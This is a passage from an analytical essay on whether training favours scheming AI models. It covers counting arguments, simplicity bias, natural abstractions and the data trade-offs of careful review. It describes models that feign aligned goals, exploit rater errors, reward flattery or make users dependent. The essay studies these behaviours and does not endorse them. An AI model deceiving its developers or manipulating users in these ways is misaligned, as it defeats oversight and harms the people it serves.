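In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised a related argument, the counting argument, which says that scheming is likely because many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. They argued that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise, because almost all the functions that fit a set of correct labels make mistakes on other inputs. But networks often do well on new inputs, so the number of functions of each kind is a poor guide to which kind training selects.

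This is a strong reply to a pure counting argument. Hubinger's version is less vulnerable to it because he relies on a bias towards simplicity, which is a common explanation of why networks generalise. But Belrose and Pope also rejected the idea that a network has a separate slot for its goal, and that objection does affect Hubinger's version. Carlsmith has similar doubts about relying on this idea. If a network's goals are spread through many habits and rules, we may learn very little about which model is simpler by comparing the lengths of two goal descriptions.

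The natural abstraction hypothesis also has implications for scheming. A model can't pretend to share a goal until it understands that goal. Some alignment researchers have worried that a natural goal makes deception more likely, because a model will understand it sooner. Others expect the opposite, because a model may simply adopt the intended goal if it can represent it easily.

The second effect looks larger if simplicity determines which model training produces. Suppose the intended goal is unnatural and takes 10,000 bits to specify. An aligned model has to store all of them, while a scheming model can store a short goal of its own and infer from the situation what its developers want. If the intended goal is natural, the aligned model needs only about 14 bits to point to it, and the scheming model's advantage drops from nearly 10,000 bits to a handful. A natural goal may make deception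 possible earlier in training, but it removes most of deception's simplicity advantage.

### Whether a stronger bias would help

Some researchers think that alignment failures don't come from too weak a simplicity bias. In their view, the simplest program that fits a large body of text will contain a good description of the world, because the world is consistent and errors in the text rarely allow a program with a worse description to predict it better. But they think the simplest program that fits human ratings as well as possible won't share the raters' values, because raters make mistakes and a program that exploits those mistakes gets a lower loss.

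Mistakes in abilities also tend to get corrected later. If a model wrongly learns that most logarithms begin with the digit 2, its code will fail, and it can look for the cause. A model that has learned to make users dependent on it gets no such signal, so whether it tries to change depends on what it already values.

When the unintended behaviour is simpler, the best argument for a stronger simplicity bias is that it would let developers use fewer examples and check each one more carefully. As in the case for alignment by default, a behaviour that takes 50 bits to specify instead of 10,000 needs about 3,900 examples instead of 690,000. Reviewers with 10,000 hours could then spend more than two and a half hours on each example instead of 52 seconds. The model would also be more likely to connect its behaviour to one concept of what people want, rather than learn a long list of special cases.

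*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a similar hope that, if feedback comes close enough to expressing human values, the simplest way to fit it may be to adopt the intended behaviour and treat the errors as noise. That is less likely when the errors also have a simple explanation, such as a habit of rewarding flattery. Emergent misalignment shows how readily a model can infer the kind of character that would produce a few thousand training examples.

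Using fewer examples also has a drawback. The features a network prefers depend on how much data it has, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) also argues. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so with little data a network may learn a heuristic that follows the developers' instructions in most cases but not all. A small, carefully checked dataset would contain fewer mistakes for the model to exploit, but it might also contain too few of the difficult cases that distinguish such a heuristic from the intended behaviour.
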